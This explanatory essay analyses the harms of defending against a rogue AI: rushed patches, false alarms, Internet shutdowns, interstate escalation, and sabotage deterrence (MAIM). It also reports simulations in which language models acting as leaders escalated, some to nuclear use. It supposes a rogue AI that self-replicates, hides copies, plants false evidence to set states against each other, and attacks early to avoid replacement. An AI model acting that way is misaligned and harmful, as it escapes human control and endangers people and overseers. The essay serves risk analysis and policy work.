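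CrowdStrike tested new versions of Falcon extensively and released them first to a few early users, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the July update by a faster route meant for responding to new threats. An automatic checker should have stopped the faulty update, but the checker also had a bug. CrowdStrike does not blame AI for the error. Still, defensive AI would need similar access to many machines, and its developers would face the same choice between speed and testing.

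A good compromise is to send updates in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its faulty update crashed 8.5 million machines. If 1% of those machines had received the update first, only about 85,000 would have crashed. During an hour's wait between stages, a rogue AI that doubles daily would grow by only about 3%. But one that doubled every 54 minutes, the pace of copying in Palisade's test, would more than double.

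Even repairing software, the mildest form of defense, can cause outages if people rush it. In November 2026, flights across the United States stopped for hours, some Microsoft services were down for days, and banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had serious failures. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that sources at Wall Street banks and the NSA blamed updates meant to keep out AI attackers. A congressional official told the newspaper that organizations were installing "a lot of patches all at once" because AI had found so many flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) give similar accounts.

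Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, thinks the rush to prepare for AI attacks is a likely cause of only some of the outages, according to Alspach (2026), in *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks*. But the problem will probably continue. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade old systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them. The NCSC's call for fixes within hours also leaves organizations little time to test them.

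Mistakes in security work can also kill people. In September 2025 the Australian phone company Optus accidentally cut off emergency calls for almost 14 hours during a routine upgrade to a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reports that about 75% of 605 callers could not get through, and that two of the failed calls ended in deaths. No attacker was involved, but the inquiry found at least ten mistakes. During a fight with a rogue AI, engineers would make changes like this in a hurry on many networks at once.

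### How often would an alarm be right?

Defenders could also shut down a system that was never rogue. Suppose that 1 AI system in 100,000 is rogue, and that a detector is 99% accurate both ways, so it flags 99% of rogue systems and clears 99% of harmless ones. If it checks ten million systems, the results are:

| | Rogue | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 | 100,098 |
| Cleared | 1 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,902 |
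| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 1 flagged system in 1,000 is really rogue, because harmless systems are so much more common. In general, if a share *b* of systems is rogue, and the detector flags a share *s* of rogue systems and a share *f* of harmless ones, then:

**Chance that a flagged system is rogue = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))**

If defenders shut down everything the detector flags, they shut down about 1,010 harmless systems for every rogue one. This is worthwhile only if leaving a rogue system running would do, on average, more than 1,010 times as much harm as shutting down a harmless one. An AI about to release an engineered disease would easily meet that threshold, but one stealing computing time would not. Defenders can lower the threshold by responding more gently. If an alarm only leads a person to look at the system, a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

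An alarm is more likely to be right when rogue systems are common. If 1 system in 100 is rogue, half of the flagged systems are rogue. Alarms are therefore least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when rogue copies are few and would be easiest to remove.

A second detector helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In that case, if defenders act only when both raise an alarm, about 1 flagged system in 11 is rogue. But if their mistakes have the cross-family correlation of 0.26, only about 1 in 270 is. A different kind of evidence may be better, such as the owner's account of what the system is supposed to be doing.

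In April 2010 a false alarm by McAfee's antivirus program disrupted hospitals. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice, explains that an update made the program mistake a normal Windows file for malicious code, and computers stopped working properly when it tried to clean the file. About a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients without traumatic injuries, according to the Deccan Herald. Defensive AI would have to judge behavior, which is harder than recognizing a standard file. For example, an AI agent backing up a hospital's records would log in to many machines and copy large files, as a rogue AI might.

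A rogue AI could also cause false alarms on purpose. If it made a power company's software look infected, the defenders might shut the software down and cause the harm themselves. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that proposed building defensive AI into power grids also calls for hardening it against tampering, since it would sit deep inside critical infrastructure.

Frightened people might not wait for a detector. In RAND's exercises, some players thought civilians might have to destroy robots and other machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that people might need some of that equipment to end the crisis.

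### Electromagnetic pulses and an Internet shutdown

None of the real outages came close to a catastrophe, so they are better evidence of the ordinary harms of defense than of H. People could do far more damage if they became desperate enough to attack the infrastructure itself. Vermeer examines two ways of doing this and finds serious problems with both.

The first is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* from nuclear warheads exploding in space. Each pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovers.

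Such an attack could easily hurt people more than the AI. Long cables pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so the pulse might badly damage the power grid. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's strength to a tenth, and large data centers may have similar protection, so the AI's servers might survive while the cities around them lost power. Many data centers have their own generators, and an AI could later restore itself from a backup. People would be short of clean water and medical care, and would have lost the computers and communications they needed to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack on them.

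The other option is to shut down the Internet to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The Internet has no central off switch. Its networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and it has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work.

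A government could instead try to disable the systems that direct traffic. One of these is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its main servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all twelve switched the servers off, most lookups would probably fail after a day. People would then struggle to find anything online, but an AI could keep a list of numerical addresses and carry on. Disabling the system that networks use to find routes to each other would be more thorough, but it would require control of nearly all the companies that run the Internet's backbone, many of them outside the United States.

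An AI might therefore keep using the Internet after most people had lost it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove its copies without the Internet to help them coordinate. They would also have to cope with failures in banking, traffic control, public safety and industrial equipment. The CrowdStrike outage caused billions of dollars in losses by affecting less than 1% of Windows machines, and an Internet shutdown would affect far more machines.

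Vermeer thinks AI tools would do less damage to infrastructure than either of these measures, because the tools can target particular machines. They could still do harm, as the Welchia worm did when it flooded networks while removing the Blaster worm. If people know where the AI is running, cutting power to one group of data centers would also do much less damage than a pulse.

In all four of RAND's exercises, players wanted to strike back at the rogue AI but were not sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A government that has no good way to isolate a data center may be more tempted to use pulse weapons. In that case, defensive AI could reduce the harm from the fight, even though it does some harm itself. This is a reason to develop targeted tools before a crisis.

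### Helping bystanders manage without their computers

Backups and manual controls limit the damage from a rogue AI's attack, and they protect people just as well after a faulty update or a false alarm. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for this kind of resilience. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other and leave little time to correct mistakes. If so, better defensive AI will not prevent every outage, so people also need to be able to recover quickly.

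The players in RAND's exercises reached similar conclusions. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a communication channel that the AI had not compromised. They also wanted to shut down particular machines instead of all of them, but did not know which were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that owned them. Governments and companies could work much of this out in advance, without building any new AI.

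Resilience also makes it harder for a rogue AI to use bystanders as a shield. If defenders promise never to disconnect hospitals, the AI has an obvious place to hide. But if a hospital can treat patients safely without its network for a few days, defenders can disconnect it, remove the AI and restore the records from a clean backup.

Backups work only if they cover what people need most in an emergency. When Optus's upgrade went wrong, the network rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls. Companies whose systems ran in the cloud recovered from the CrowdStrike outage faster than those that relied on physical computers, according to Parametrix. They might not have that advantage in a fight with a rogue AI, which could be running in the same cloud.

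Working by hand has risks too. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers, and that medical errors are more likely when they do. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced to use their emergency procedures by a successful cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average. Hospitals that have practiced only for a short outage would not be ready for one that long.

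## Would rival states see defensive AI as a threat?

Defensive AI could also cause a catastrophe by starting a war. Suppose engineers at a data center in China find an American program deleting files on their servers. The US government says the program was hunting a rogue AI. But it broke in as an attacker would, and the engineers can't tell what else it did. China's leaders then have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to believe the US. E, the escalation term in the formula for the change in risk, depends on how often such encounters happen and how governments respond.

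### When does one state's defense alarm another?

The security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four cases. Jervis was writing about conventional and nuclear weapons, so which case fits defensive AI is a matter of judgment.

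| | Rivals can't tell defense from offense | Rivals can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking is easier | The most dangerous case: hunter/killer AI, and autonomous forces if they favor the attacker | No dilemma, but aggression may pay: patching and monitoring while software is still full of flaws |
| Defending is easier | A milder dilemma: autonomous forces if they favor the defender | The safest case: patching and monitoring once defenders fix nearly every flaw |

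Hunter/killer AI is the worst case. It breaks into other people's machines, so rivals can't easily distinguish it from a cyberweapon, and attackers still have the advantage in software. Even a state that only wants to be left alone therefore has a reason to arm itself and strike early.

Patching a hospital's software threatens nobody, and other states can see that. While software is still full of flaws, an aggressor can gain by attacking, but its neighbors can at least protect themselves without alarming each other. But an AI that finds flaws in Windows in order to fix them can also find them for an attack. Other states will therefore care whether the state using the AI publishes the fixes, which would reassure them, or keeps the flaws secret.

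Whether rival states see monitoring as a threat depends mostly on where the sensors are. A government is plainly defending itself when it watches its own networks for rogue AI, but it is spying if it hides sensors in a foreign phone company.

Autonomous forces, such as a drone swarm guarding a data center, look much the same whether their owner plans to defend or attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that very large swarms would favor the defender. If so, states would still worry about each other's drones, but they could protect themselves without outbuilding their rivals.

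The problem is harder with software than with older weapons because a program's purpose can change as soon as someone gives it new instructions, whereas a fortress can't be used to invade a neighbor. A promise that a hunter is purely defensive therefore does little to reassure rivals unless its limits are hard to remove. For example, it could work only on machines whose owners had installed software to let it in, as the ARPANET's operators did for Reaper.

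### A game of deploying or holding back

Two states can both prefer a world without hunter/killer AI and still end up deploying it. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, with higher numbers being better. The other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Deploy | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for both is that neither deploys. The worst outcome for a state is to hold back alone, because its rival can then enter its networks and it has no equivalent weapon. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

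- **Hold back:** 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- **Deploy:** 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is at least as good as deploying only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. If each state thinks the other will probably hold back but puts the chance at only 60%, both deploy and get 2, when they would have got 4 if both had held back.

Now suppose each state patches its software and keeps good backups, so that holding back alone is worth 1.5 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 2.5*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/3, so the same 60% confidence is more than enough. This fits Jervis's more general conclusion that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does less harm. Protective tools therefore reduce the pressure to build hunters, even when states trust each other no more than before.

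In this game, restraint could also collapse in an emergency. The payoff of 4 for mutual restraint assumes that no rogue AI is loose. If one escapes and that payoff falls to 2.5, each state does better by deploying, whatever its rival does. Deploying yields 3 rather than 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 (or 1.5 with good protection) if the rival deploys. Both states therefore deploy and get 2, although they would each get 2.5 if both held back. An agreement not to build or use hunters could therefore fail when a rogue AI appears, unless it also includes a plan for a joint response.

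### Who was behind the attack?

In RAND's 2025 crisis exercises, called Robot Insurgency, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour exercise four times, each with a different group playing the president's top national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players in the fourth group were all officials.

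At the start, players learned of a massive cyberattack but not who was responsible. They favored very different responses to each suspect:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act forcefully to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
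| Rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

Players feared further attacks, and this uncertainty made them favor more aggressive responses. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. If they had already retaliated against China, they would have attacked the country whose help they now needed most. The United States can't easily mobilize against China and work closely with it in the same week. A real government might have to wait longer than a week to learn who was responsible, since OpenAI took eleven days to recognize its own models' work at Hugging Face.

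How sure a government should be before it retaliates depends on how the harm of striking an innocent state compares with the harm of failing to strike a guilty one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first is 20 times the second. If the chance of guilt is *q*, the expected harm is 20(1 − *q*) from striking and *q* from waiting, so striking is better only if *q* is above 20/21, or about 95%. Governments can use a much lower standard for measures that would help no matter who is guilty. RAND's players suggested several, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications.

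Deception makes attribution harder still. A rogue AI could plant evidence against a state to set its opponents against each other. A state could also launch an attack and blame it on a rogue AI, and if other governments readily accept this excuse, more states will be tempted to use it. Generous and colleagues write that one way deterrence could fail is if states can no longer confidently attribute attacks, because an aggressor holds back only if it thinks others might identify it.

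The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what would happen. All the players acted as American officials, so nobody represented China's view. The researchers also wrote the scenario to explore a loss of control, which may be a much less likely cause of a large cyberattack than a hostile state.

### Escalation at machine speed

Governments might not have a week to investigate if both sides let AI respond automatically. Suppose an American hunter disables one Chinese server by mistake. China's defensive AI takes this for an attack and disables two American machines, the American system disables four in return, and each response after that doubles the last. The tenth response disables 1,024 machines. At one response a minute, reaching that point takes ten minutes. If a person has to approve each response and takes an hour each time, it takes ten hours, and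 leaders have time to call each other.

The size of each response matters as well as its speed. If each response does 20% less harm than the last, the total damage never exceeds five times that of the first incident, however fast the machines act. A rule that automatic responses must do less harm than whatever provoked them could stop a spiral that human approval would only slow down. But it would work only if both sides' systems measured harm correctly, because a system that overestimated the damage to its own side would respond too strongly.

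Researchers have studied a related danger, that AI could escalate conflicts, by having language models act as national leaders or advise them in simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarize these results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The models Rivera's team tested are long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated in simulations.

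In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, and could announce one action and take another. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. They never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and strikes made the other side back down only 25% of the time.

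Payne found that deadlines can drastically change a model's behavior. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. This is especially relevant to defensive AI because a rogue AI that doubles every day would put defenders under similar time pressure. Payne notes, however, that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

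The simulation also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so its opponent, like the Chinese engineers who find a hunter on their servers, could not tell whether the act was intended. Twice, an accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much more restraint with a different method. They had eight models choose from a list of options in 151 written scenarios, with variations. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but to threaten their use 8% to 22% of the time. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases the model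 chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A leader who asked such a model for advice only once could therefore get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war largely by chance.

Small changes to a question can also affect how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) finds that all eight models it tested escalated more when prompts emphasized coercion, and that emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

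None of these experiments tested defensive AI on a computer network. Payne's crises took place between fictional states in a game that one side had to win. The multiple-choice test left out options that real leaders have, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. Neither study compared the models with people. Lamparth and colleagues did in 2024, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experiments are a good reason not to let a language model decide how to answer a suspected attack, but they can't show how likely a war is.

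### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some researchers think states should openly threaten each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate others through AI, or seemed likely to lose control of its AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would therefore avoid provoking the others. Barnett and Scher think this situation may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. Rivals could begin by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model, and in extreme cases could destroy data centers or the supply of AI chips.

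The threat of sabotage works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses because a state that could shoot down its rival's missiles would have less to fear from starting a nuclear war. Under MAIM, better security at an AI laboratory could alarm rivals for the same reason. Patching a hospital's network threatens nobody, but hardening the data center that trains a country's most powerful models could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Yet a laboratory that stays open to sabotage is also easier to steal from, and a stolen model could become the next rogue AI.

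Hunter/killer AI could seem even more threatening. Developing it would probably require a powerful and secretive AI project, which rivals could mistake for an attempt at dominance. The finished system could also be very good at sabotaging their projects.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests several ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would develop better cyberattacks so that they didn't have to bomb anything. They would make it widely known that they were ready to use these cyberattacks, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a larger attack. They would also watch each other's projects, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory.

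The most serious practical objection to deterrence is that states may not know how far a rival has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress is harder to observe than the deterrence proposal suggests. A government could act too late if it underestimates its rival, or attack a harmless project if it overestimates it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat of sabotage works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make any balance it creates temporary. It also argues that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation, so the danger of sabotage doesn't by itself make racing the better choice.

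Another dispute is about who the aggressor would be. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the real coercion is the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage can be self-defense. The reply is convincing if the rival is seeking dominance, but that is hard to observe. A state that was building hunters only to fight rogue AI could be sabotaged by a rival that justified the attack as self-defense.

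More familiar kinds of deterrence have the same weakness. Generous and colleagues worry that an AI breakthrough could prevent the United States from responding to an attack. They suggest that the country prepare many different weapons so that it could always retaliate, but acknowledge that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

### Can a threat stop a rogue AI?

The usual way to deter a state is to threaten it with punishment. This works because governments know roughly what other governments value and where to find those governments. They might not know either of these things about a rogue AI, which could have copies in dozens of countries and goals that nobody has worked out. RAND's players faced an AI that didn't communicate with them, and they wanted to understand its motives before trying to talk to it.

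A threat also works only if the opponent can do better by complying. If people intend to delete a rogue AI whatever it does, it gains nothing by surrendering. They could promise to store it instead if it surrendered, but the AI would have to believe them, and some copies might stay hidden in case the promise was broken.

*Deterrence by denial*, which means convincing an attacker that it will fail, is more promising. Defenders don't need to know where the AI is or what it values, as long as it can see that an attack wouldn't achieve its goals. Patching, backups and broad protection against disease help, and don't require threatening another state. Denial can still fail against a model that attacks early because it expects its developer to replace it.

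### A common enemy

Rival states also have a strong reason to cooperate, since a rogue AI that spreads around the world endangers them all. In every one of RAND's exercises, players thought that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against the rogue AI. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

Purely protective tools are the easiest to share. Companies in the United States and China use much of the same open-source software, so a fix that either country publishes can protect both. When a country publishes a fix, its intelligence agencies lose a flaw they could have used for spying. Publishing is therefore a fairly convincing sign of good intentions, since a state planning a cyberattack would want to keep the most useful flaws secret. Sharing methods of detecting rogue AI is riskier because the AI might learn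 them too. Sharing a hunter would give a rival both a cyberweapon and the secret flaws it exploits.

Defensive AI could make war less likely. A government that can keep a rogue AI out of its own networks has less reason to bomb the foreign data center the AI came from. Good monitoring also leaves better records of what an intruder did, which could stop a government from blaming the wrong country. E could therefore be negative for patching and monitoring, meaning they lower the risk of escalation.

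In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on resilience and avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Rivals should find this less alarming than a bid for dominance. But the strategy also includes new ways to counter enemies' AI-enabled military forces, which rivals might not see as purely defensive.

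### What could states agree on?

Governments could agree to notify each other before a hunter crosses a border. In the example of the Chinese data center, advance warning would make the American explanation much easier to believe. The warning could include a cryptographic signature so the engineers could recognize the program and check who sent it. But if the rogue AI intercepted the warning, it would know that hunters were coming and perhaps how to spot them. The signature also couldn't prove that the program did nothing except hunt.

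A hotline is simpler and has fewer drawbacks. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis, so that officials in both countries would already be familiar with the threat. It would need separate equipment, because a rogue AI might control ordinary phone and internet connections or imitate an official's voice. A hotline is cheap and would be useful whether the attacker was an AI, a terrorist group or a state, so it is probably the best place to start. But it would help little in an exchange that lasts only ten minutes, so states also need limits on automatic responses.

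The safest joint response would be for each country to remove the rogue AI from machines on its own territory, using shared tools and information. No foreign software would have to break in, so the removal would look much more like patching than like hunter/killer AI. But some governments would act slowly, lack the skills or refuse. States could agree in advance on how to handle those cases, such as by sending a team at the government's invitation or cutting the affected networks off from other countries.

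According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nobody yet has a way to verify that an advanced model used by a military won't escalate a conflict catastrophically. Agreements will therefore be more reliable if they cover things each side can check for itself, such as whether its networks contain the other side's software.

Leaders signed the Paris Call, the most recent international agreement on these problems, on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They commit to sharing information and to early warning systems, and recognize the value of timely reports on serious cyberattacks and losses of control over AI.

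The commitments are much weaker on what to do after a warning. Signers agree only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help." Developers promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, which would not stop a rogue AI that had copied itself elsewhere. The text contains no rules for hunting software or for automatic responses to an attack. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak to be effective. Neither the United States nor China signed it, so it creates no channel between the two governments most likely to send hunting software into each other's networks.
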